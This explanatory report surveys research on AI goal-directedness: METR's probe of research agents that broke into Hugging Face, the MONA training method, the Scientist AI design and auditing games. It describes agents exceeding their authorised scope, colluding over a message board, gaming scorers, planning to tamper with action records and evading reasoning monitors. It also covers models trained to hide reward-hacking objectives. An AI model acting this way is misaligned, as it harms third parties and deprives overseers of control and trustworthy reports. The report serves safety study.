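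During training, doing the task and getting the score would usually have called for the same behaviour, just as getting the coin and going right did in CoinRun. When the task is impossible, they call for different behaviour. The incident is therefore better evidence of a goal acquired in training than the shutdown experiments are, though that goal still concerns the task at hand. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents had a long-term project of their own.

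Unclear instructions also can't explain much of what happened. METR found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and found no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Inconsistent error of the kind that Hägele and colleagues measured doesn't fit well either, because over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board in the period quickly joined the attack. However, the agents were reading one another's messages, so their decisions were not independent.

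The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain as the pursuit of a score. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in order to get information for the others. One agent agreed to end its run early for such an experiment when others urged it to, even though it had a very large budget left. But it had also written that its run might already be worth almost nothing, because it believed the scorer would disqualify it, so it may not have thought it was giving up much.

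An agent with more to lose behaved differently. It had proposed a way for agents to send back information about the scorer after they finished, and had prepared to do so itself. Shortly before submitting its work, it decided that the benefit was too small to justify the risk to its own task, and removed what it had set up. So in this case, at least, the agent put its own score ahead of helping the others.

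The agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that developers had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of the helping. Only a few agents gave weight to ethical limits. One refused to join the attack because it considered it malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan accepted the veto. No agent reported the attack to a human, and METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

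To find out whether the research model had lasting goals, investigators would have needed to vary its situation, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did with Gemini. They could have given it solvable tasks, told it truthfully how the scorer worked, or removed the other agents, then checked whether it still went out of scope. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and restricted access to it.

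The origin of the behaviour was also outside METR's remit. OpenAI says the research agents had trained while an unintended message board and internet access were available. In May, one agent in training had left a note asking others for a file it couldn't reach. Training may therefore have taught the model to look for help in this way, but someone would have to examine the training runs to find out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine which training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

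### What written reasoning can and can't show

Both investigations relied on the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used it to decide which explanation to test, and METR learned from it about a false belief that the agents' actions alone would not have revealed.

The agents' written reasoning is also fairly credible in this case, because they didn't seem interested in disguising it, even though it openly described the cheating. By contrast, at least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions to deceive the scorer, and about 7% altered parts of that record in small tests. METR is not sure why the agents didn't disguise their reasoning, but suggests that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on written reasoning may be part of the explanation. If developers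 punished models for what they wrote, the models might learn to write something more acceptable while doing the same things.

Still, a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what produces an action. A tendency from training might never appear in it, much as a person who always locks the front door may not think about burglars each time. A model can also write a reason that didn't cause the action. The best available check is to compare the reasoning with what the model does when circumstances change, but METR could not do this for the research model.

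Newer models may provide less of this evidence. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's written reasoning can be monitored. Monitorability here means the extent to which a model's written reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour, according to the definition quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI measured it in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where the company gave the model an incentive to evade the monitors.

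OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade monitoring under adversarial conditions, but that the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. The company had not seen Astra hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Overall, it found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

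A model could become harder to monitor without becoming more inclined to misbehave. But if Astra did break into another company's systems, investigators might have much less evidence than METR had.

### Withholding a model

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and Astra 0% of the time. This large improvement in behaviour could have several causes. Astra might care less about its score, give more weight to limits on its authority, or recognise a test that resembles a famous incident. A model's written reasoning would normally help to distinguish these causes, but Astra's is less informative.

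If a model repeatedly went beyond its authorised scope in a test like this one, its developer could withhold it for that behaviour alone, without knowing whether it was pursuing a score, trying too hard to be helpful or seeking something else. This would keep the model from the public but leave any goals it had unchanged.

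## Training that does not reward long-range plans

A developer could change what a model's training rewards, rather than withhold the finished model. Reinforcement learning normally gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to make preparations that bring benefits much later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to remove that credit, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

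The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Some reward hacks take a single step, such as telling a user what he wants to hear. MONA is meant to prevent hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a check now so that bad work passes later.

### Credit for what comes later

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the aim at each step *i* is to choose the action that maximises

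E[*r*_i + γ*r*_{i+1} + γ²*r*_{i+2} + …],

where the *r*'s are the rewards from this step onwards and γ sets how much later rewards count. An action that earns nothing itself therefore still becomes more likely if high rewards tend to follow it later in the task.

MONA replaces this sum with

*r*_i + *A*_i,

where *r*_i is the immediate reward and *A*_i is the approval of an overseer, who judges how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a group or another model, but has to judge the action without seeing how things turn out. This takes only a small change to the training program, which cuts each attempt into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and then trains as usual.

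Suppose an AI bookkeeper works in two steps. First it either reconciles the accounts or turns off a program that looks for errors. Then it submits a report and earns points for every entry that nobody flags. The table shows the value of each first action when γ is 1.

| First action | Reward now | Reward at step 2 | Approval | Total, ordinary | Total, MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconcile the accounts | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
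| Turn off the checker | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Under ordinary training, turning off the checker scores 10 and reconciling the accounts scores 6. Under MONA, reconciling the accounts still scores 6, but turning off the checker scores 0. The overseer only had to see no reason why turning off the checker would help with the bookkeeping, even if she didn't recognise the trick.

MONA removes the reward for turning the checker off, but if the checker were already off, a sloppy report would still earn 10 points at the second step. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, so the bookkeeper could gain by persuading the overseer that the checker was broken.

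### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but had no instructions to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program earned points for the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The researchers had to tell Gemini that it was a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

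After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to write tests that a wrong program could pass. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to higher scores than MONA on the models' own tests and lower scores on a hidden set of good tests.

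It isn't obvious why MONA avoided the easy tests, since they were also correct. Filan (2025) raised this in a podcast interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper. Lindner agreed that rewarding only correctness would not push a model away from easy tests, although he thought a model would be unlikely to start with them. He suspected that the scoring model also slightly preferred thorough tests, despite its instructions. The researchers didn't run a version that rewarded only correctness. The result therefore probably depends on an overseer having at least a vague sense of what a good test looks like, and Lindner thinks it is realistic to expect that of people.

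In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's nationality, Welsh or English, always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so without using nationality the model could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. A second model penalised any mention or hint of nationality in the summary.

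Ordinary training pushed the score well above 0.4 with almost no penalties. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, the score fell sharply, so the model must have been using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was listed as Welsh, the summary mentioned her "very low debt-to-income ratio", and when she was listed as English, it described her expenses as "leaving very little disposable income". With MONA and the same rewards, the score settled at about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

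The third experiment used a 4-by-4 grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole and earns a point for each. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects one going in. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then get both boxes into the hole. The researchers trained a separate policy that pushed in just one box, and based approval on how many points that policy would go on to earn from each position. Blocking the camera didn't help that policy earn points, so the agent got no extra approval for doing so.

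*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for the neural-network version of this experiment, from data the original team released. The ordinarily trained agents blocked the camera and scored twice 91.5% of the time, and did what the designers wanted 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a network that already blocked the camera every time, and the network unlearned the trick. This shows that MONA can remove a trick as well as keep a network from discovering one.

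### Setting the horizon

The *training horizon* is how many steps of reward count towards an action. It is 1 in MONA and the whole task in ordinary training, but a developer can choose any number *M* in between and maximise

E[*r*_i + γ*r*_{i+1} + … + γ^(*M*−1)*r*_{i+*M*−1}] + *A*,

where *A* is now the overseer's approval of the position reached after those steps. The training horizon is different from the trained system's planning horizon, which is how far ahead it takes consequences into account. A developer can set the training horizon directly, but can only hope that the planning horizon follows.

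In the camera grid, the researchers tried training horizons from 1 step to 50, the length of a whole game. Agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons often failed to get any box into the hole, but a somewhat longer horizon compensated for the errors. Lindner told Filan that a fairly wide range still worked, about 5 to 15 steps. The safe range was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps. Outside a toy grid, a developer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest trick takes, so she would have to guess and choose a short horizon.

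Shortening an agent's planning horizon doesn't always make it safer or reduce its total reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths. The rewards along the first are 1, −10 and 100, for a total of 91, and the rewards along the second are −1, 10 and −100, for a total of −91. An agent trained to look one step ahead takes the first path. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the first again. In the same way, an agent with a short horizon could carry out a long trick without planning it, if the first few steps happened to bring high rewards.

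Horizons longer than one step also let some reward from beyond the horizon influence how the agent learns to act. With a horizon of two, training reinforces the first action based partly on what happens at the second step, and what the agent does at that step depends on training that counted the reward at the third.

The developer also decides how much work counts as one step. In Lindner's example, trainers might let an agent doing research work for an hour and judge whether its approach is promising, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. He would choose the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. The method doesn't limit how much the agent plans within a step.

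MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit inside one step. In the programming experiment, models sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with the length penalty. They expect single-step tricks to be easier to spot, as long as the steps are small enough for someone to evaluate accurately.

### The cost in performance

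MONA will usually get less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. This didn't matter in the programming experiment, where the measured reward was a poor guide to what the researchers wanted, and MONA produced better programs. It would matter for a task with a reliable score, such as Go. Farquhar and colleagues mention the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a top professional. The move baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant, and a human overseer would probably not have approved it beforehand.

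Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this is a poor example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur and seeing how far it got beyond amateur level. Lindner liked the idea but had no plans to run the experiment.

One theorem shows that perfect MONA training does at least as well as an expert if the approval is the reward that the expert could expect to earn from that point on. The trained system picks the best next action on the assumption that the expert will then take over, and does the same at each later step. An overseer can also approve things she couldn't have thought of herself. Lindner often sees research proposals that he recognises as excellent but would never have thought of, so he expects that a system trained on his approval could become a better researcher than he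 is. But collecting such judgements for every step is expensive.

### When the overseer's foresight brings the plans back

MONA depends on the overseer not using actual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by changing the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model, which did not learn during the experiment, and based approval on whether that copy's loan decision was right. The hidden use of nationality returned. The summaries earned no reward from the model's own later decisions, but the model learned to write them in a tone that swayed the copy.

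An overseer can cause the same problem just by forecasting well. Suppose the bookkeeper's overseer asks a panel of forecasters what score to expect after each first action. The forecasters have noticed that scores rise to 10 when the checker is off, but they haven't asked why. Turning off the checker now gets an approval of 10, which beats the 6 for the other action, even under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues accept that prediction markets could fail in this way.

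Richard Ngo had made a more general version of this objection in 2020. In his example, as Filan recounts it, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines how the rest will go. She foresees a book that sells well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Filan concluded that the danger arises when the overseer foresees the high reward but not the bad way of getting it. She won't approve the action if she can't see that it leads to a high reward, or if she foresees both the reward and the bad method.

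Lindner doubts that this combination is common outside prediction markets. But Filan described a case that seems ordinary, in which the AI hands part of the job to a company or another program. The overseer can tell that the company or program will probably meet its target, but not how. People routinely delegate work on this basis, and they would often approve of an AI system doing so.

Approval is safest when the overseer judges only whether an action would help her finish the task herself, but this also limits the system to plans that she could carry out. At the other extreme, she could let the system finish the task and base her approval on the result, but that would be ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues usually recommend that she predict how useful the action will be to the system, without seeing what the system does next.

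### Does MONA remove goals?

MONA removes the reward for multi-step strategies whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues still want their agents to follow long-term plans that make sense to the overseer, so the method isn't meant to produce a system without goals.

They also prove that if the approval is perfect, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the whole task. Ordinary training also aims for an optimal policy, so the two methods can end with the same one, and no test of the finished policy could then show which method produced it. Training a system one step at a time therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be less goal-directed. In the camera grid, the MONA agent gets one box into the hole almost every time. It seems about as goal-directed as the agent that blocks the camera, but it works towards the result its designers wanted.

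A language model may also have learned long-range planning from its earlier training on human writing. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah point out that a model trained only to predict the next word can still write whole paragraphs. They also describe how MONA could fail with an agent that already has goals, which may differ from its reward. The agent might think about its situation and take a single action that commits its future self to those goals. MONA gives it no incentive to do this, but training will reinforce the action if it also looks useful to the overseer.

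In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality in its summaries because of a sign error. The ordinarily trained model still conveyed nationality through tone instead of mentioning it. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality, and that this affected what it tried during training.

### Replication and use since 2025

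Heath, an independent researcher, reran the simplest version of the camera experiment, which uses a table instead of a neural network. He then replaced the ideal approval with simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the trick of blocking the camera to score twice. With the best classifier, the agent never used the trick, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time.

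This result is weak evidence about whether MONA is safe with a realistic overseer because, as Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything will also fail at cheating. His best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the cheating back.

Lindner told Filan that the original team had wanted more realistic demonstrations, but that training language models on tasks with many steps was still very hard when they began. He expected it to be much easier by 2025. In the comments on the blog post, one author wrote that the core team had moved on to other work and hoped others would continue this research.

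Lindner called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots, "kind of MONA already", because developers usually train the model on people's judgement of one response at a time. But they increasingly train language models on tasks with many steps. Lindner said in June 2025 that models trained to reason at length often get a reward only at the end, which gives every earlier step credit for the final result.

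Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of early 2025, but to watch for reward hacking and correct it. When a reader of the blog post asked why companies weren't already using MONA to build agents, one of the authors replied that he worked at one of these companies and wouldn't speculate in public, but that there wasn't much serious reward hacking yet. His point about reward hacking is less reassuring since the break-in at Hugging Face.

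The camera experiment comes close to measuring how the training horizon affects goal-directedness, but the researchers counted only how often agents failed, did the intended task or cheated. With a short horizon and no approval, the agents couldn't do the task. With good approval, they could do it with the same short horizon. At least in this small world, a short horizon prevented goal-directed behaviour only when it also left the agents unable to do the task.

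Xu and Rivera's experiment with language models varied how often feedback came, but not how far back each reward counted. A developer cannot learn from either experiment whether training a language model with a shorter horizon would make it less goal-directed.

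## Designing a system without goals, the Scientist AI proposal

MONA still trains a system to take actions that an overseer finds useful. A more radical approach is to train a system only to explain and predict, and never to reward it for the effects of its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called *Scientist AI*. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the work, is a Turing Award winner.

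The system proposed in 2025 has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. The system could help scientists with their research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

Similar ideas had been proposed before. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building "tool AI", which would work like Google Maps, which finds a route and shows it to you but doesn't drive the car. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that tools would lose out to agents, which don't have to wait for people and can choose what to learn or compute next. In 2019 Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* described advanced AI as a collection of services that each do a limited task, with no single agent in charge.

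*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an AI system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences. Earlier work considered containing a finished superintelligence and letting it only answer questions.

### From a question to a probability

Preparing the data means separating facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a *communication act*, a record that somebody said something. "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards" is a true record of a false claim. The system also has to consider whether each claim is true, because its truth could explain why somebody made it.

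Training then aims at the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad initial beliefs and taking all the data into account:

P_n(*y* | *x*) = P_0(*y* | *x*, D_n).

Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context of the question, D_n is a fixed set of *n* records, and P_0 stands for the initial beliefs. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a realistic set of data, so a network called the Predictor learns to approximate it. A second network, the Explainer, suggests other statements that might help answer the question.

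Suppose someone asks whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, and the only evidence is its maker's announcement that it does. The Explainer might generate the statement "The maker would have announced success whatever its trial found". Assume that, before the announcement, this statement had a 60% probability of being true and the drug had a 50% chance of working. An honest maker would announce success only if the drug worked, so the total probability of an announcement of success was 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

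The announcement makes it more likely that the maker is dishonest, because dishonest makers always announce success. The new probability is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. If the maker is dishonest, the announcement is worthless as evidence and the drug still has a 50% chance of working. If the maker is honest, the drug works. So the answer is

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625.

A system trained to imitate text would learn that drug makers announce success 80% of the time. A Scientist AI should assign a probability of 80% to "the maker will say that the drug works" and 62.5% to "the drug works". Real questions involve too many statements to check every combination, so the system would sample some combinations and average the results. It can also show the statements it used, so a reader who trusts this maker can see where she disagrees with the system.

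Separate code then releases or withholds the answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system answers and if it doesn't, and compares the two using log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If answering would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would increase by 0.70. If it would raise the probability from 1% to 1.2%, they would increase by 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the code would withhold the answer in the first case and release it in the second.

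### What the design leaves out

The Predictor should know as much about the world as an agent would, but it can't act and has no memory that lasts from one question to the next. Separate code runs any searches or tools instead, following rules that people can inspect. The labelling of claims should also keep the Predictor from picking up human drives, such as self-preservation, by imitating what people write.

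Most importantly, its developers may not reward or select a version of the Predictor based on what happens when people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this property *consequence invariance*. A company couldn't even keep the version its customers liked best, since pleasing customers is a consequence of the Predictor's answers. The company could record later events as data for a new version to explain, but it couldn't use them to score the version that had influenced them.

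Bengio and colleagues also say that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, though they think experiments that start from one could still provide useful evidence. A developer who followed the design strictly would therefore give up the cheapest way to get a capable system.

### What LawZero has published

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives its initial funding as $40 million, while TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* gives $30 million. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. He thinks a system that monitors an agent must be at least as intelligent as the agent.

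In January 2026, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio said he had become very convinced that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. LawZero released its formal argument for this in July. The paper contains proofs and informal arguments but no experiments. It specifies what the data labelling must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the paper a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team proposes experiments to test them.

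Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale. LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI since then. Researchers therefore have no trained system to test, behaviourally or mechanistically, and the claim that the Predictor will have no goals depends entirely on the argument for the design.

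### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The basic argument is that the training data are fixed before training begins, so the network's answers cannot change them. The network can therefore get a better score by describing the data more accurately, but not by influencing the world.

One objection is that forecasts can change the outcomes they predict once people act on them. Suppose a bank's customers stay calm if the published chance of its failing is below 50%, and otherwise rush to withdraw their money. The bank has a 5% chance of failing in the first case and a 95% chance in the second, so forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate. If developers rewarded the system for the accuracy of its published forecasts, it could learn to choose forecasts for their effects.

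Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor never gets this reward. It treats the release of a forecast as an outside event, and estimates what would happen if the system released one number or another. The released forecast *q* should then satisfy

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and "do" means that we suppose somebody releases *q*, whatever the reason. Both 5% and 95% satisfy this, so the separate code has to choose between them by a written rule, such as picking the less harmful one.

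This is a good explanation of why the Predictor would have no reason to steer. But the whole system still steers, since releasing a figure of 5% instead of 95% probably saves the bank. Bengio and colleagues accept this and want such choices to follow explicit rules that people can check.

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because people react to it. If drivers stay at home when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50%, the real chance might be 10% after a high forecast and 90% after a low one. A forecast of about 50% would be the closest, and it would still be wrong by 40 points either way. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal also included the option of asking what would happen if the system didn't exist or had no effect on the world. The system would then forecast a 90% chance of a jam. Nobody would have chosen this number for its effects, but once drivers heard it, the real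 chance would fall to 10%.

The 2026 paper also tries to define mathematically what it means for a system to have no stake in the outcome. Roughly, swapping two futures that were equally likely beforehand should not change how the system is trained. In the paper's example, a counter moves one step left or right each turn, and if the system forecasts a probability between 25% and 75% that it will move right, that becomes the actual probability. The system could therefore steer the counter while making only accurate forecasts.

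To steer the counter towards position 5, the system would have to push it right at both 3 and −3. A predictor that met the definition couldn't do this, because the situation at −3 mirrors the one at 3. If it pushed right at 3, it would have to push equally hard left at −3. But it could steer the counter towards 0, by pushing left at 3 and right at −3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception.

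A partly trained Predictor will make uneven errors, so the paper requires only that the training process be even-handed. But an even-handed process can still produce a system that steers in one direction. If training treats left and right alike, for example, a network that steers towards 5 is no more likely than one that steers towards −5, but either could appear. The paper also says that even-handedness is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour.

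### Predicting agents without being one

A second objection is that a system can't predict agents without modelling them. To predict a chess player's next move, it may have to search for good moves, and to predict a fraudster it has to work out how to deceive people.

Bengio and colleagues reply that modelling somebody's plan is different from choosing answers to carry it out. A detective can work out which window a burglar would try without wanting to rob the house. If the data suggested a hidden hostile agent was at work, an honest Predictor would give a higher probability of harm, and the separate code would withhold more answers.

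The distinction seems sound, but much depends on what people ask the Predictor. The 2026 paper argues that the design loses no ability, because an accurate Predictor could in principle do ordinary text prediction if asked how probable each possible next word is. Somebody could then ask which word a skilled fraudster would write next, add the most probable one, and repeat until the letter was complete. The letter would be fraudulent even though every probability was accurate. The design is meant to avoid imitating people, but anyone with unrestricted access to the Predictor could use it to build an imitator.

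### Goals that might form during training

The third objection is that learned optimisation may arise inside the Predictor, much as planning arose in the Sokoban network.

Bengio and colleagues' main reply is a theorem about the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised Predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply the share in a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

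The theorem follows easily from the definitions, so its usefulness depends on whether the two numbers are small. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In its example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm, the Predictor might have to approve a harmful reply in 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000. The paper offers this calculation as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independent errors.

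In practice, errors in a neural network often have a common cause. For example, a network might make most of these errors because it has wrongly learned that users' emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless. If one network in 100 learned this, R could be closer to 1 in 100 than to 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues warn that their estimate of rarity could fail if the harmful errors lie in directions in which networks vary easily.

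They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm, and because an internal optimiser would have to show up in the system's explanations or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises. But they concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, so its explanations may not reveal everything. They also restrict the argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones. An optimiser that waited for one important question might do its damage with a single answer and add very little to the average error.

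Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors and show that an estimate of R was too low, but finding none wouldn't prove that the estimate was right.

A proof that both numbers were tiny would not show that a Predictor had no goals, because under the theorem, a Predictor is dangerous only if using it raises the probability of a specified harm by more than a set amount. A Predictor that slightly altered its forecasts so that people would ask it more questions would have a goal, but it would not count as dangerous unless somebody had specified that as a harm.

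### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even if the design works perfectly and the Predictor has no goals, a customer can still use it to build an agent. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* describes a way to do this, which is to tell a planning tool to keep coming up with actions that make a goal more likely, and then to carry them out.

With a Scientist AI, this takes a short program. The program lists possible actions, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the goal, carries out the one most likely to succeed, adds the result to the context, and repeats. For a shop trying to meet its monthly sales target, the first round might look like this.

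| Action | Probability of meeting the target |
| --- | --- |
| Lower the price | 45% |
| Write to former customers | 50% |
| Post fake reviews | 70% |

The program posts fake reviews. The Predictor only gave three honest probabilities, and would have given the same ones to someone investigating the shop. But if shoppers stopped trusting reviews, the third probability would fall and the program would write to former customers instead. The combined system would therefore pass the adaptation test, at least for the goal of selling more.

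The combination can also acquire intermediate goals that nobody wrote down. If the program asks about sales at the end of the year, the Predictor will tend to assign a higher probability of high sales to an action that makes the program harder to switch off, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. This prediction can be correct even though the Predictor itself has no goal of staying on.

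This arrangement is still better for a developer than a goal hidden in a network's weights. She can read the goal in the program, and her code can block questions that would lead to fake reviews, if she thought to specify that harm. But a customer with a copy of the Predictor could remove that code. Bengio and colleagues say the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't, and they leave the safety of such systems for later work. LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions.

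### The demand for agents

AISafety.info gives reasons to expect people to build such agents. Once a system plans much better than people do, requiring a person to approve each step makes it slower and less profitable. Some tasks, such as a difficult new research programme, may need a system that can act for itself. And some people will build agents just because they can. Shah's argument from economic efficiency and Gwern's argument about tools support the same conclusion.

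Bengio and colleagues answer part of this. The code around the Predictor can search databases and run simulations, so the Predictor needn't be an agent to get new information. But this shows only that the design could be competitive. An agent trained directly on results can still learn tricks that a predictor's training wouldn't reward, and some of them will be useful to its owner.

Grace is less sure that buyers want as much agency as possible. A system with goals saves its owner the work of deciding what to do, but the more freely it looks for ways to reach a goal, the more the owner loses if the goal was specified slightly wrong. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. So Grace expects the most profitable system to be a limited agent rather than something close to a utility maximiser. She thinks it will probably still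 be more of an agent than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the owner.

Events in 2026 fit parts of both views. According to Infobae, Bengio said that most leading AI companies are still pursuing autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. This is evidence that companies expect agents to sell, but it doesn't show how much freedom buyers want those agents to have. Grace would expect buyers to choose a coding agent that stays within its instructions.

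The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates Grace's point about harm to others. OpenAI's later test for agents that exceed their authorised scope suggests that the company saw unlimited initiative as a defect.

Grace's argument gives companies a reason to limit their agents, but little reason to sell a system with no goals. A shop owner who wants more sales will usually pay more for a program that increases them than for a list of probabilities. Scientist AI's first buyers may be people who need an independent check on somebody else's agent, since a system with goals of its own would be a liability in that role.

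## Research that would give developers the choice

Anyone who buys a Scientist AI as a goal-free check on another system has only the argument for its design as evidence that it lacks goals. To get better evidence, researchers need to check their tests on systems they already know to be goal-directed or not, just as a laboratory checks a blood test on samples from people known to be ill and people known to be well. AI researchers usually call these reference systems *model organisms*, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

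### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team plants something in a model, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. These games usually follow the example of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found it.

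People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a replay with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often fixated on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The most important tools were those for looking inside the model and for searching its training data. Outside auditors may lack both kinds of tool, which developers have for their own models.

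Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 reference systems from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted 14 behaviours, each in four models. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was hidden in it. It succeeded if any guess was correct. Its success rate was 35.5% with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue. The way the models were trained made at least as much difference. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. A developer doesn't know which combination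 her own system most resembles.

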